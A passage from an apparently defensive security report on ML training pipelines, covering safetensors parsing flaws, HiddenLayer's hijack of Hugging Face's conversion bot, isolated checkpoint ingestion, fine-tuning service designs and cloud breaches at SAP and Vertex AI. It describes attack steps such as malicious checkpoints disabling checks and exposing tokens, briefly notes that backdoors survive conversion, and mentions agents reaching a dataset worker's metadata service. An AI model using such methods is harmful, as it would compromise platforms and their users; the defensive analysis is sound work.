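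The library's size calculation could also overflow. For example, a tensor of shape 2³² by 2³² has 2⁶⁴ elements, a count that wraps around to zero in a 64-bit integer. The calculated size would then match an empty range, and the library could crash when a program tried to use the tensor. Another weakness was that a header could list the same tensor name twice. Hugging Face's parser rejects such headers, but other JSON parsers keep either the first entry or the last, so two programs could load different weights from the same file.

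Hugging Face fixed the overflow and made the library reject extra data at the end of a file. The auditors had suggested banning tensors with no elements, but Hugging Face still allows them because PyTorch and other libraries produce them. An operator who writes a validator for safetensors files needs to know about this exception and the fixed flaws, since other programs that read the format may still have those flaws.

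The main drawback of safetensors is that it cannot store arbitrary Python objects. That rarely matters to someone who only wants a model's weights, but a researcher resuming an interrupted run may also need the optimizer's settings and the learning-rate schedule.

### What Hugging Face's converter loaded

Hugging Face created a service to help publishers move their models to safetensors. A user entered the name of a repository on a web page, and the service downloaded the repository's `pytorch_model.bin`, converted it and opened a pull request to add the new file. The pull request came from SFconvertbot, an official Hugging Face account. Anyone could request the conversion of any public repository without a token from its owner.

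Converting a pickle file to safetensors requires reading the pickle file, and Hugging Face's converter read it with an unrestricted `torch.load`. In 2023, Dahlgren and colleagues had described a scenario in which an attacker uploads a malicious model to the Hub and takes control of the machine that converts it. They left the severity undetermined because they did not know whether Hugging Face ran the script on the Hub or how it protected the machine.

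In response, Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation prompt to the script, and the auditors marked the issue as resolved. This helps people who run the script on their own computers. But the warning directs people who don't trust a file to the hosted service, which ran the same code without the prompt.

In February 2024, HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* showed that a malicious model could run code in the hosted service. The researchers first tested a model on their own copy of the converter. Their code ran, but the conversion failed because the script found too large a difference between the sizes of the original and converted files. They then changed the model so that its code replaced the size check in the running script with a harmless function. The altered model passed through Hugging Face's live service, which opened a pull request for it.

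The converter opened these requests with the bot's access token, which it kept in an environment variable that the model's code could read. The researchers made the service send a web request to an address they controlled, which confirmed that it could contact outside servers. They did not take the token, but an attacker could have sent it out the same way.

### What the bot's token could have done

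With that token, an attacker could have opened pull requests on any repository on the Hub under the name of an official service. A repository's owner normally has to accept a pull request before any files change, but owners had good reason to trust the bot, and two versions of a model's weights are hard to compare by eye. HiddenLayer found that Microsoft and Google had both accepted the bot's pull requests in some of their repositories. One was for a Google image model with 3.8 million downloads in the previous month, and it was the only pull request Google had accepted for that model.

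Some users could have received a forged file without the owner's approval. Hugging Face's *Make using safetensors files automated*, a change to the Transformers library from about the same period, lets the library load safetensors weights from an open pull request when a user asks for them and the repository has none. On public repositories, it accepts only pull requests from the bot's account, but this check would not have stopped an attacker with the bot's token. The bot's standard message also tells owners that the demo on their model's page will use the converted file even if they never merge it.

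HiddenLayer describes another possible attack, in which the malicious model stays in the converter and tampers with other people's models as they pass through. The researchers tested this on an imitation of the service that they built on Hugging Face's platform. They replaced one of its functions, reloaded the page and found that the replacement was still active. This makes the attack plausible, but they did not try it on the live service. Users who converted private repositories had to enter their own tokens, so an attacker who controlled the converter could have stolen those too.

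HiddenLayer found no sign that anyone had tampered with the Google model. It noted that the converter ran in a container on a platform where any user can run code, so the main danger was to repositories and their users, not to Hugging Face's internal systems.

### How Hugging Face responded

HiddenLayer told Hugging Face about the problem before publishing, to give the company time to shut down or protect the service. Hugging Face does not appear to have published a response. The service was still running in March 2026, and by then Hugging Face had changed the script to load files in PyTorch's restricted mode. This should stop HiddenLayer's original model, unless the installed version of PyTorch has a flaw that defeats the mode.

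The same process still loads the untrusted file and opens the pull request with the service's token, so another flaw in restricted loading could again give an attacker access to the token. The script reloads the converted file and compares every tensor with the original, which helps detect mistakes. But this comparison runs in the same process, so malicious code could disable it, as HiddenLayer's model did with the size check.

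Converting a checkpoint to safetensors moves the danger from the people who download the converted file to the machine that opens the original. Like the dataset worker that attackers took over in July 2026, that machine needs better protection than an ordinary training machine.

### An isolated ingestion stage

An operator who needs pickle checkpoints should assume that any of them may contain code that takes over the program that loads it. That program should therefore have access to nothing of value, which requires separate processes for downloading, converting and checking the file.

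The downloader has network access and, for private models, a read-only token. It fetches one fixed version of the repository, records a hash of each file and never parses the weights. Once the files are saved, the operator starts a disposable worker to convert them. The worker has no credentials, no outbound network access and no access to the cloud metadata service. It has read-only access to the checkpoint and can write only to an empty folder with a size limit. It should also have limits on memory and running time, and preferably its own virtual machine, because code can sometimes escape from a container.

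The worker should still use PyTorch's restricted mode. Some older checkpoints contain Python objects that this mode rejects, and the operator can then choose to load them without restrictions. This is defensible only because the worker holds nothing worth stealing and has no network access. The worker outputs only a safetensors file, even if the original repository contained many other formats.

When the conversion finishes, the operator destroys the worker before anyone reads the output. Otherwise, malicious code could wait for the check to finish and then replace the file. A separate process, preferably in a memory-safe language, then checks that:

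- The stated header length is below a fixed limit and fits within the file.
- The header is valid JSON and contains no duplicate names.
- The tensors have exactly the names, shapes and number types that the operator's own copy of the configuration predicts.
- Each tensor's range in the file has the right length, according to arithmetic that detects overflow.
- The ranges start at zero, have no gaps or overlaps, and end at the last byte of the file.
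- The metadata contains only entries that the operator expects.
- The values are finite and within a plausible range.

The checker cannot confirm that the new weights match the old ones, because it would have to load the pickle file to compare them. A malicious checkpoint could therefore make the worker write different weights. The attacker gains little from this, since the author of the checkpoint could have put those weights in the original file. This holds only if each checkpoint gets a new worker. If one worker converted several people's models, a malicious checkpoint could alter the ones converted after it.

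A public conversion service also needs a process that holds the bot's token and opens the pull request. This process must take the repository's name from the user's request, not from the worker's output, because that output could name somebody else's repository. HiddenLayer's model would still have run its code in such a service, but the code would have had no access to the token or a network connection, and it could have affected only the repository the model came from.

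### The cost for a 70-billion-parameter model

A checkpoint with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each occupies 140 GB. The table shows how much data each step reads and writes when the operator processes the whole checkpoint at once.

| Step | Read (GB) | Written (GB) | Storage in use afterwards (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download | 0 | 140 | 140 |
| Convert in the worker | 140 | 140 | 280 |
| Check and copy to trusted storage | 140 | 140 | 420 |
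| Delete the two temporary copies | 0 | 0 | 140 |

Compared with downloading the checkpoint and using it directly, the stage adds 280 GB of reading and 280 GB of writing. At 1 GB a second, this takes a little over nine minutes if the reads and writes don't overlap. The download takes about 19 minutes on a connection of one gigabit a second. The operator runs the stage once, however many training jobs later use the checkpoint.

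Publishers usually split a model of this size into several files, called shards. If there were 30 equal shards, each would be about 4.7 GB. An operator who downloaded, converted and checked them one at a time would need about 9 GB of temporary storage instead of 280 GB, and the worker would need much less than 140 GB of memory. The converter in MaxText, Google's library for training large language models, similarly saves memory in its example for a 70-billion-parameter model by loading tensors only as it needs them.

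A Llama-style model with 80 layers has 723 tensors, and at about 120 bytes per entry its headers total roughly 87 KB of the 140 GB. An operator who knows which architecture to expect can therefore limit headers to one megabyte, a hundredth of the library's own limit. Keeping the original pickle file for later investigation takes another 140 GB of storage, which costs about $3 a month at two cents per gigabyte.

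### What conversion leaves unchanged

Conversion does not remove a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. The backdoor is in the weight values, which a correct converter preserves exactly. A converted model can therefore be safe to load and still give dangerous answers.

Dahlgren and colleagues point out that the safetensors library does not check for infinity or NaN ("not a number"). Most calculations that involve NaN produce NaN again, so one NaN weight can spread through a model and ruin a training run. Hugging Face's comparison of the old and new tensors happens to reject NaN, because NaN does not equal itself, but infinities pass. A huge finite number can also overflow in a later multiplication. The checker should therefore look for NaN and infinity, and also compare the largest value in each tensor with those in similar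 models.

The configuration, tokenizer and chat template remain as the publisher wrote them. Blizine (2026) quotes security researcher Divyanshu's warning that developers treat `tokenizer.json` as configuration although it determines what the deployed system does. In a fine-tuning job, a tokenizer with two swapped entries would make the model learn from the wrong tokens without producing an error. Keeping the original developer's copy, as suggested earlier for configurations and chat templates, also works for tokenizer files. If the model is unfamiliar, each file needs to be reviewed.

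The pickle file also stays in the repository, because the bot's pull request only adds the safetensors version beside it. A program that loads the pickle file will still run any code in it. If a user requires safetensors in Transformers, the library may fetch weights from a pull request that the publisher never reviewed. Training jobs can avoid both problems by loading only local files that the checker has approved.

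### Scanners, signatures and internal registries

A pickle scanner reads the instructions in a file without executing them and looks for calls to dangerous functions. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* presents the Hub's list of each file's imports as one of several precautions, alongside signed commits and trusted publishers. Scanning takes little effort and catches careless attackers. But EleutherAI concedes that the Hub can at most flag suspicious-looking files, and the security company Checkmarx notes that users can still download flagged files. Attackers can also use the published evasion techniques that Ali and Case tested.

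In an ingestion stage, a scanner is most useful before conversion, when it can reject obvious malware and alert the security team. A clean scan does not justify giving the worker a network connection. HiddenLayer, which sells model-scanning software, recommends scanning every model before use.

A valid signature shows only that the holder of a particular key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. Kasimir Schulz, director of security research at HiddenLayer, says in Blizine's article that checksums and signatures work for a model that somebody has already established to be safe. Checksums and signatures would have done little against an attacker inside the conversion service. The forged pull requests would have come from the genuine bot account, and if the converter had also held a signing key, the attacker could have signed the forged weights with it.

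Signatures are more useful for files passed between the operator's own machines. The checker can sign the hash of each file it approves, and training jobs can reject any file without that signature. The worker never has the key, so code in a malicious checkpoint cannot sign its own output.

Published advice supports parts of this design. Girnus recommends loading models in isolated environments, signing them, and recording where each one came from. Cherny advises against loading an untrusted model on a system with production credentials. HiddenLayer argues that arbitrary code, even in a sandbox, should not run in the same application as an important community service, which amounts to separating the converter from the bot. None of the three mentions a separate check of the converted file. Without one, the next program in the pipeline must rely on output from a worker that an attacker may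 have controlled.

Existing converters often download, convert and upload a model in one process. MaxText's example passes a Hugging Face access token to the converter, which downloads the model and writes the result to a cloud storage bucket. That is reasonable for official weights from a developer the operator trusts. If the model is a stranger's pickle file, any malicious code in it would have the credentials and network access an attacker needs.

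Many companies already have a package registry where they can keep approved checkpoints. JFrog's *Hugging Face Repositories* explains how to make Hugging Face's software fetch models from JFrog's registry, Artifactory, instead of directly from the Hub. Training jobs then need a token only for the registry, and the company can block their access to the Hub. A registry that passes on the Hub's files unchecked would still deliver malicious pickle files. To prevent this, the operator can give training jobs access to a single repository in the registry and allow only the checker to write to it.

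## Fine-tuning services that accept only data

Customers of a data-only service send examples and a few settings, and the provider trains its own base models with its own code. The provider therefore doesn't have to convert strangers' checkpoints, and most of the dangerous files described so far never reach it. OpenAI runs a well-documented service of this kind but is closing it.

### What OpenAI accepts in late 2026

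OpenAI stopped taking fine-tuning jobs from new customers on May 7, 2026. On July 2 it also shut out organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create jobs until January 6, 2027. On January 14, OpenAI will shut down the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models on which the service now depends, along with every model fine-tuned from them. The restrictions make the service harder to attack, because an attacker who wants to submit a file must now be an existing customer or take over a customer's account.

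OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning service has probably ended already. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model produces answers, and a grader rates them. The grader is a scoring program or model that the customer specifies. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the service supported only o4-mini, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists October 23, 2026 as that model's shutdown date. Microsoft (2026) was still extending o4-mini reinforcement fine-tuning to more regions of its cloud in April. Microsoft also fine-tunes open-weight models such as Llama-3.3-70B on customers' files, so data-only services are likely to outlast OpenAI's.

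OpenAI's customers send their examples as JSONL, a text format with one JSON object per line. The file size limit in the table comes from OpenAI's *Upload file*, and the other limits come from its *Create fine-tuning job*, *Supervised fine-tuning* and *Vision fine-tuning*.

| What the customer supplies | Limits |
|---|---|
| Training file | JSONL only, at least 10 lines, up to 512 MB |
| Images | JPEG, PNG or WebP, up to 10 MB each, 10 per example and 50,000 examples with images |
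| Base model | A supported OpenAI model, or the ID of an earlier fine-tuned model |
| Passes over the data | 1 to 50 |
| Batch size | 1 to 256 |
| Learning-rate multiplier | Any number above zero |
| Random seed | 0 to 2,147,483,647 |
| Suffix for the new model's name | 1 to 64 characters |

This is close to the design recommended earlier for services whose customers choose settings. Each setting has a fixed type, and most have a range. The largest permitted seed is the largest signed 32-bit integer, so a customer can't send one that wraps around to a negative number. The learning-rate multiplier has no stated maximum, and a huge value could make the weights overflow, but that would ruin only the customer's own model. Customers select files and models by ID, so they can't enter a path on OpenAI's machines.

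### One training file from upload to finished model

OpenAI does not publish the software behind the service, but its documentation and error messages reveal most of the steps. A job starts with validation, in which a text decoder and a JSON parser read each line, then a validator checks the line's structure against the permitted format.

In *Fine Tuning for Vision models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user describes a rejected file. The error identified the first line and third message, quoted the unsupported content type and listed the permitted ones. Its wording matches Pydantic's, a Python validation library with a Rust core, so OpenAI was probably using it at the time. A memory-safe validator is a good choice for the first program that reads an untrusted file. The error also repeated only the customer's own text, which is much less useful to an attacker than the memory address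 that vLLM returned.

The file may then go through automated screening for harmful content. For reinforcement fine-tuning, OpenAI starts this screening when the customer creates a job, and the customer can reuse a screened file without waiting again. If a language model does the screening, its tokenizer also processes the customer's text, and an operator listing the parsers on the path to training could easily overlook that tokenizer.

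Next, the provider's software joins each conversation into one sequence, with markers between the turns. The customer supplies the messages but not the template, so the template attacks described earlier are not possible. The provider still needs to be careful with text that looks like a marker, because a customer could forge the start of a turn if the tokenizer treated that text as a real marker. Such a forgery would affect the model but not the machine.

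The tokenizer converts the sequence into token IDs. OpenAI publishes a tokenizer called tiktoken, whose core is also written in Rust, and the service probably uses it or something similar. Even with Rust's memory safety, a very long string without spaces can be slow to tokenize. A length limit before this step prevents one line from occupying a worker for hours.

The examples then reach the framework as arrays of token IDs and labels that OpenAI's code has built. The customer influences the arrays' values and lengths and chooses the batch size, but OpenAI decides which kernels run. After training, OpenAI keeps the model on its servers and the customer calls it by name. A customer who continues training an earlier model therefore supplies weights only indirectly, in a file that OpenAI's software wrote.

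### Images sent as web addresses

A training example can include an image as a web address or as Base64, which encodes the image's bytes as text inside the JSONL file. Base64 uses four characters for every three bytes, so a 512 MB file can hold at most 384 MB of images. With web addresses, a customer can use 50,000 examples with ten 10 MB images each, for a total of 5 TB. The forum user had about 1,000 images totalling 1.5 GB. They found Base64 unsuitable for that many images and did not want the complication of putting them on public web pages.

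A provider that accepts URLs needs a program that fetches whichever ones its customers choose. The program must refuse internal addresses, including the cloud metadata service that the agents tried to reach through Hugging Face's dataset loader. It should check the IP address before connecting, and again after every redirect, because an attacker can point an ordinary domain name at an internal machine. OpenAI lists "inaccessible URL" among its reasons for skipping an image. If the program could reach the internal network, a customer could use such messages to work out which machines exist there.

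OpenAI scans images before training and excludes any that show people, faces, children or CAPTCHAs. The scanner must decode each image, and the training software may decode it again, so both need the isolation described earlier for decoders. If the training software downloaded the image again, the customer's web server could send a different file from the one OpenAI scanned. Training on the same bytes that were scanned prevents this.

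Fireworks AI, which also offers fine-tuning, requires customers to encode training images in Base64 and lists only PNG and JPEG as supported formats. It therefore doesn't need a program to fetch the images or a WebP decoder, but customers have to upload every image.

### What framework CVEs mean for a data-only service

Exploiting most of the vulnerabilities in TensorFlow's and PyTorch's CVE lists requires an input that a data-only service does not accept. The table sorts the flaws described so far by whether a customer could trigger them when the provider chooses the model, code and configuration.

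| Type of flaw | Example | Can a customer trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious graph or layer setting | TensorAbuse, the Grappler bug | No |
| Unsafe checkpoint loading | CVE-2025-32434, CVE-2026-24747 | No, unless the service accepts weights |
| Code in configuration or templates | Hydra's `instantiate()`, chat templates | No, if settings have fixed types |
| Malicious tokenizer file | CVE-2026-1260 in SentencePiece | No |
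| Malformed messages between workers | CVE-2021-41220 | No |
| Out-of-range token ID or label | The embedding lookup | Not with text, if the tokenizer matches the model |
| Unexpected sequence lengths | Row boundaries in ragged tensors | Only within the provider's length limits, if its own code counts the tokens |
| Bug in processing text | CVE-2025-52566 in llama.cpp | Yes, if the service's tokenizer has a similar bug |
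| Bug in decoding images | The libwebp flaw | Yes, if the service accepts the format |

A customer of a text-only service could trigger none of the seven TensorFlow bugs traced earlier. A customer who could send images could trigger the PNG leak if the service decoded them with TensorFlow. The seven bugs are not a representative sample, but they suggest that the provider should pay more attention to vulnerabilities in its image libraries, tokenizer, JSON parser and web client than to the total number in its framework.

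When a new framework CVE appears, the provider can check whether a customer's file or settings could determine the argument that triggers the bug. If they could, the fix is urgent whatever the severity score; otherwise, it can usually wait for the next routine update. The provider has to repeat this check whenever it adds a feature. For example, if a service started accepting pre-tokenized files, customers would control the token IDs, and every old bug involving an unchecked index would become relevant.

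Kernel bugs also matter more if an attacker has already taken over an isolated parser, because the attacker could then send malformed arrays to the training process, which holds more valuable credentials and data. The training process should therefore check the lengths and token IDs it receives, even from the provider's own parser.

### Graders that run on OpenAI's servers

OpenAI's fine-tuning service became less strictly data-only with the addition of reinforcement fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Graders* describes graders that compare text, get a score from another model, or run Python code written by the customer.

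OpenAI runs the Python code on its own infrastructure. The code must be smaller than 256 kB and has no network access. It can use two processor cores, 2 GB of memory and 1 GB of disk space for up to two minutes. The customer can use a fixed set of packages but cannot install others. OpenAI does not specify what separates the code from the rest of its systems.

The customer can run any Python code in that environment, so OpenAI's protection depends on the sandbox, not on the packages being free of bugs. The customer could also test a grader on a single answer without starting a training job, which is convenient for development but would give someone probing the sandbox quick results.

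The grader returns only a number to the training process. If it raises an error or returns an invalid value, the service records a score of zero. This protects the training process well, because even a grader that has taken over its environment can send the training process only a score.

Starting a new virtual machine each time the service runs the customer's grading code would be slow. A training file can contain 50,000 examples, and if the service sampled four answers to each, it would run the code 200,000 times in one pass. The provider can reuse one virtual machine for the whole job, since the grader receives only that customer's data, but should destroy it before another customer's job begins.

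The simpler graders also contain small languages that the provider has to interpret safely. Customers can insert values with double curly brackets, as in Jinja2, but the names inside must begin with `item` or `sample`, so the provider only needs to look them up in two dictionaries. If the provider used an ordinary Jinja2 environment, a customer could run code outside the sandbox for Python graders. Customers can also combine scores with a formula that permits five arithmetic operators and eight functions. The provider should parse the formula itself rather than pass it to Python's `eval`, and should limit the size of powers so that a short formula can't use up the machine's memory.

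### Reward functions in the customer's own account

The customer's grading code runs outside Amazon Bedrock, a service for using and customising AI models on Amazon's cloud, AWS. AWS's *Setting up reward functions for open-weight models* explains that the customer writes this code as a reward function and runs it on Lambda, AWS's service for running short programs. AWS's *LambdaGraderConfig* specifies that Bedrock takes the function's address, not its code. During training, Bedrock sends the function a batch of conversations with any reference answers, and the function returns a score for each conversation.

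The customer's Lambda function runs with the permissions that the customer gives it, and it can use external services. The customer can let it run for up to 15 minutes. AWS has to isolate its customers' functions from each other, but it already does this for every other use of Lambda. Bedrock's training system only has to parse the JSON that the function returns, which contains IDs, scores and named metrics. The training system should reject unknown IDs and non-finite scores.

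This arrangement transfers some of the risk to the customer. A reward function for programming tasks might test the model's code by running it, which would give that code the function's credentials and network access. AWS's *Access and security for Amazon Nova models* includes an example policy that lets a reward function call any of Bedrock's foundation models. A customer who needs only one model as a judge can restrict the policy to that model. Customers can also run generated code in a separate function with no permissions. Those training Amazon's Nova models can avoid writing code by using a model hosted on Bedrock as the judge, according to AWS's *Setting up reward functions for Amazon Nova models*.

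Bedrock also lets customers import their own models if the architecture is supported and the files are in Hugging Face's format, with safetensors weights, a configuration and tokenizer files. These requirements exclude pickle files and repositories' Python code, but the service still needs most of the checks described earlier for third-party checkpoints.

### Tinker and the customer's training loop

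Tinker, a service from the company Thinking Machines Lab, gives customers more control without running their code on its training machines. A customer writes an ordinary Python script and runs it on their own computer. As Thinking Machines Lab describes the arrangement, the script handles the data, the loss function and the training loop, while the company handles distributed training on GPUs. The script calls a few remote operations:

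- `forward_backward()` runs the model on a batch and calculates the gradients.
- `optim_step()` uses the gradients to update the trained weights.
- `sample()` generates text from the current model.
- `save_state()` stores the training state on the company's servers.

The script can call these functions in any order and as often as the customer likes, so the customer can write a supervised or reinforcement learning algorithm without sending any Python to the service. They can also use their own loss function. Tinker returns the log-probability that the model assigned to each token. The script calculates how the loss would change with each log-probability and sends the results back as weights for a standard loss. The service then calculates the right gradients without running the customer's function.

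The table compares the location of the customer's code in the three designs.

| Design | Customer's code | Where it runs | What the training system receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Python grader | Scoring function | OpenAI's servers | One number per answer |
| Bedrock's reward function | Scoring function | Customer's AWS account | Scores and named metrics |
| Tinker | Whole training loop | Customer's computer | Token IDs and arrays of numbers |

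Tinker's design also moves most of the parsing to the customer's machine. According to the documentation for retrain, a separate training tool that can use Tinker, the tokenizer and dataset load on the user's machine. A malicious dataset would therefore threaten the customer's computer, not Thinking Machines Lab's cluster. But Tinker accepts images for some models, and the server must still decode them.

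A Tinker customer sends token IDs directly, both for the input and for the targets used to calculate the loss, so no tokenizer on the server limits them to valid values. In the earlier example of an embedding table with 32,000 rows, the customer could send the ID 40,000. The service must check every ID against the model's table before passing it to a GPU, and must also check that arrays have matching lengths and finite values.

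### Several customers' adapters on one base model

Thinking Machines Lab uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA) so that several training runs can share the same machines. LoRA leaves the base model's weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional weights, called an adapter. For a layer with weight matrix W, customer i's adapter consists of two narrow matrices, Aᵢ and Bᵢ. The layer converts an input x into

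y = Wx + s·BᵢAᵢx,

where s is a fixed scaling factor. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16,777,216 weights. An adapter of rank 32 has one matrix of 32 by 4,096 and another of 4,096 by 32, which together contain 262,144 weights, or one sixty-fourth as many.

The service saves memory by keeping one copy of W for all users. At two bytes per weight, ten copies of a 70-billion-parameter model would occupy 1.4 TB, while a shared copy needs 140 GB. Ten rank-32 adapters covering the main matrices of a Llama-style model add about 8 GB, plus several times that for gradients and optimizer state.

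According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Under the Hood*, Tinker assigns each job to a pool of machines that repeatedly run training steps in unison. One step may involve several LoRA models, often belonging to different users. Each cycle lasts about ten seconds, according to the lab's *Async and Futures*. Such a pool can process customers in turn or combine their examples in one batch. In a combined batch, the software multiplies all the examples by the base weights W at once, then uses an index to apply the right adapter to each example. During the backward pass, it calculates gradients only for the adapters and must add each customer's gradients to that customer's adapter.

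If one process handles several customers, their adapters, examples and gradients are in the same memory. The operating system prevents one process from reading another's memory, but it does not separate customers inside a process. Tinker's pools may handle several customers in one process, although a provider could instead keep each customer's adapter in a separate process and exchange only the intermediate results between processes.

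A memory-safety bug has worse consequences in a shared process:

- An out-of-bounds read could bring another customer's weights or examples into the attacker's calculation. Tinker returns numerical results after each operation, so the attacker could learn something from every cycle. At ten seconds each, there are 8,640 cycles a day.
- An out-of-bounds write on the GPU, which would normally damage the attacker's own model, could change somebody else's adapter. A write to the base weights would affect every customer in the pool until the process reloaded them.
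- A crash would interrupt all the jobs in the pool. Even a working safety check can cause this, as PyTorch's check for invalid token IDs does on an Nvidia GPU.

Software that combines adapters often uses custom GPU kernels, which may lack the framework's usual checks. A wrong adapter index could also mix customers' models without accessing anything outside the reserved memory, so a memory-error detector would not catch it. A provider can test for this by training the same adapter alone and alongside others, then checking that the results agree within normal rounding error.

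The provider can reduce the other risks with a small program, preferably written in a memory-safe language, that checks each request before it enters the queue. Because the base weights should never change, the provider can also hash them regularly to detect accidental or malicious writes. After a crash, the pool should set aside the requests from the failed cycle. Customers with especially sensitive data could pay for their own pool, which removes other tenants from the process but gives up the savings from sharing.

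### Published attacks on data-only services

Most published attacks on data-only fine-tuning services target the model, for example by using harmful examples to weaken its safety training. OpenAI checks for this by testing each finished model in 13 categories, including hate and instructions for self-harm, and blocks the model if too many of its answers in any category fail.

There appear to be no published attacks on the host machines of such a service, or independent audits of them. This is limited reassurance, because outsiders can't inspect the parsers or fuzz a private copy, as researchers do with TensorFlow and PyTorch, and a provider may never publish what its own testers find. The closest public case is the breach of Hugging Face's dataset worker. The agents only had to upload datasets, but they could choose from many more formats and options than OpenAI's customers can.

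### The cost in flexibility

A provider can keep customers away from most framework bugs by not letting them change the model or training code, but customers then cannot alter the architecture or write their own training algorithm. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, another thread on the company's forum, a user complained that supervised training was available only for versions of GPT-4.1 and reinforcement training only for o4-mini. The user also worried about losing the money spent on a fine-tuned model when OpenAI retired its base model. Customers who cannot download the weights cannot keep a fine-tuned model running after that.

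Tinker avoids some of these limits. *Fine-Tuning Simplified* says that users control their algorithms while the service manages the GPUs. Users can choose among open-weight models of very different sizes, but they can train only LoRA adapters. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that LoRA often produces lower-quality models than ordinary fine-tuning, although Thinking Machines Lab says its implementation can match the latter's quality.

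Running the training loop remotely also adds delay. A script misses a whole cycle if it has no request waiting when the cycle starts. A run of 1,000 steps would take about 2.8 hours at one step per ten-second cycle, and twice as long if the script missed every other cycle. Customers can avoid most of this delay by sending each request before the previous one finishes. Tinker's operations can't express a new layer or a different GPU kernel, so a researcher who needs one has to use a service that runs the customer's own code.

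## Training services that run customers' code: SAP AI Core and Vertex AI

Customers of a training service that accepts code already run their own programs on the provider's machines, so a flaw in PyTorch or TensorFlow that lets an attacker run code gives them no new capability. The provider's safety depends on the job's credentials, its network rules and the layer that separates the job from the machine and from other tenants.

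Framework flaws still matter in a few places. If a customer's job loads a stranger's checkpoint, CVE-2025-32434 would give the stranger control of the job and its credentials. Many providers also offer ready-made containers with a framework installed, and an outdated framework exposes every customer who uses the container. The provider is exposed if its own software opens files that a job has written, for instance to test or convert a finished model. A flaw in that software could let a customer break out of the job, so the provider should patch it quickly. Routine updates to the copies of the framework inside customers' jobs are enough to protect the provider, but patches for the Linux kernel, the container software and the GPU driver are urgent.

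### What Wiz reached from an SAP training job

SAP AI Core lets companies train and run models on infrastructure that SAP operates. Each job runs as a pod on a shared Kubernetes cluster. In *SAPwned*, researchers at the cloud-security company Wiz describe what they could reach from an ordinary customer account in early 2024. They ran their own code by submitting a workflow file, the normal way to start a job, so they didn't need to exploit any flaw.

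At first the job had little access. SAP's cluster rejected pods configured to run as root, and a proxy inside the pod, part of the networking software Istio, blocked the job from SAP's internal network. But the cluster accepted two other risky settings. One exposed the proxy's processes to the job, along with an access token for the server that configures the network. The other let the job run under any non-root user ID, including the proxy's. The pod's traffic rules exempted that ID, so a job using it could contact the internal network freely.

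SAP had treated that network as trusted, and several services on it required no login:

| Service | Purpose | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Loki | Collects logs | Amazon keys that opened a store of logs from SAP's services and customers' pods |
| Six Amazon file shares | Hold customers' files | Code and training datasets, sorted by customer, which anyone on the network could read or change |
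| Tiller | Installs software on the cluster | Keys for reading and changing SAP's internal container images and packages, and a new pod with full administrator rights |

Tiller was the server component of version 2 of Helm, a package manager for Kubernetes. Helm's developers removed it in version 3 in 2019, partly because it was hard to secure on shared clusters.

With administrator rights, an attacker could have entered other customers' pods and stolen or altered their models and data. The damage could also have spread beyond SAP, because customers store keys to their other systems in AI Core so that jobs can fetch data. Wiz's researchers recovered all the keys in their test account in plain text, including those for Amazon's cloud, SAP's HANA database and a container registry. They also found an SAP key that could change images in Google's container registry, which an attacker could have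 used to plant code in SAP's own services. Wiz reports that no customer data was compromised.

Wiz reported its findings on January 25, 2024. SAP fixed the first flaw and replaced the exposed secrets on February 16. Twelve days later, Wiz reported that it had bypassed the fix with two new flaws, and SAP finished fixing all the reported flaws on May 15. Wiz doesn't describe the individual fixes. The bypass shows why Wiz recommends more than one layer of defence. As long as the internal services required no login, any new way around the proxy would expose all of them again. Wiz argues that securing those services could have reduced a complete takeover to a minor incident.

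The proxy also ran in the same pod as the customer's code, and the customer could choose some of the pod's settings. Network rules that the provider enforces outside the pod are harder for a job to evade.

### Vertex AI's custom jobs and deployed models

Vertex AI is Google's platform for training and deploying models. A customer's data is in the customer's own project, a container for cloud resources and permissions. Google runs the training job in a separate tenant project that it manages for that customer. Google gives the job a service agent, an account with permissions in the customer's project, so that it can access the data.

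Unit 42's *ModeLeak* (2024) reports that the service agent for custom jobs had far more access than a training job needs. It could read, create and delete all of the project's storage buckets (the cloud equivalent of folders) and read every table in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. A user with permission to create custom jobs could take the agent's credentials from the metadata service and gain the same access. A contractor hired to train one model could therefore have read the company's sales records if they were in the same project.

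The researchers also used information from the job's machine to download container images from Google's internal repositories. They could not determine how much of Google's infrastructure this exposed.

The second flaw affected models after training. In Unit 42's scenario, an employee downloads a malicious model from a public repository and deploys it on Vertex AI. The model's container then runs the attacker's code under an account that can read resources but not change them. With that access, the researchers found and downloaded the container images of other deployments in the project, then copied the models themselves from storage.

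The stolen files included the adapters of fine-tuned language models. Even the models' owner could not download these files, because Google's console had disabled the export button for these models.

Google fixed both flaws, as SC Media's *Google fixes 2 Vertex AI flaws that could lead to privilege escalation* also reports. Unit 42 doesn't explain what Google changed. To find out what their jobs can access now, customers have to list the permissions of the accounts those jobs run under.

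### Crossing between customers and crossing within one

At SAP, the researchers used one customer's job to reach infrastructure that held other customers' files. The researchers in the Vertex AI study reached only one customer's resources and Google's container images. Only the provider can prevent an attacker from moving between customers, because customers can't see or control its internal network. A customer can limit how far an attacker gets within its own project by giving each job an account with narrow permissions and keeping sensitive data in a separate project.

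An attack that crosses a boundary within one customer's environment can still give an outsider access. The attacker may be the publisher of a model that an employee downloaded, or someone who stole a junior employee's password. A company that puts all its teams in one project also loses the cloud provider's protection between projects.

A flaw that combined both kinds became public in June 2026. *Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026) explains that Google's Python library for Vertex AI stored uploaded models in a bucket with a predictable name and did not check who owned it. An attacker with an unrelated Google account could create that bucket first and replace the victim's model before Vertex AI read it. The attacker's code ran when the victim deployed the model. The attack worked only if the victim had not named a bucket and the default one did not yet exist in the victim's region. Google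 added a random part to the name in version 1.144.0 and an ownership check in version 1.148.0, released on April 15, 2026.

Once inside, Hadad could read models from other deployments in the same tenant project, including a complete TensorFlow model. The account that allowed this, `custom-online-prediction`, had the same name as the one in the 2024 study. Google had fixed the specific flaws from that study, but an account for serving one model could evidently still read others. Hadad tested this only in his own environment, so he did not show that an attacker could read another customer's models.

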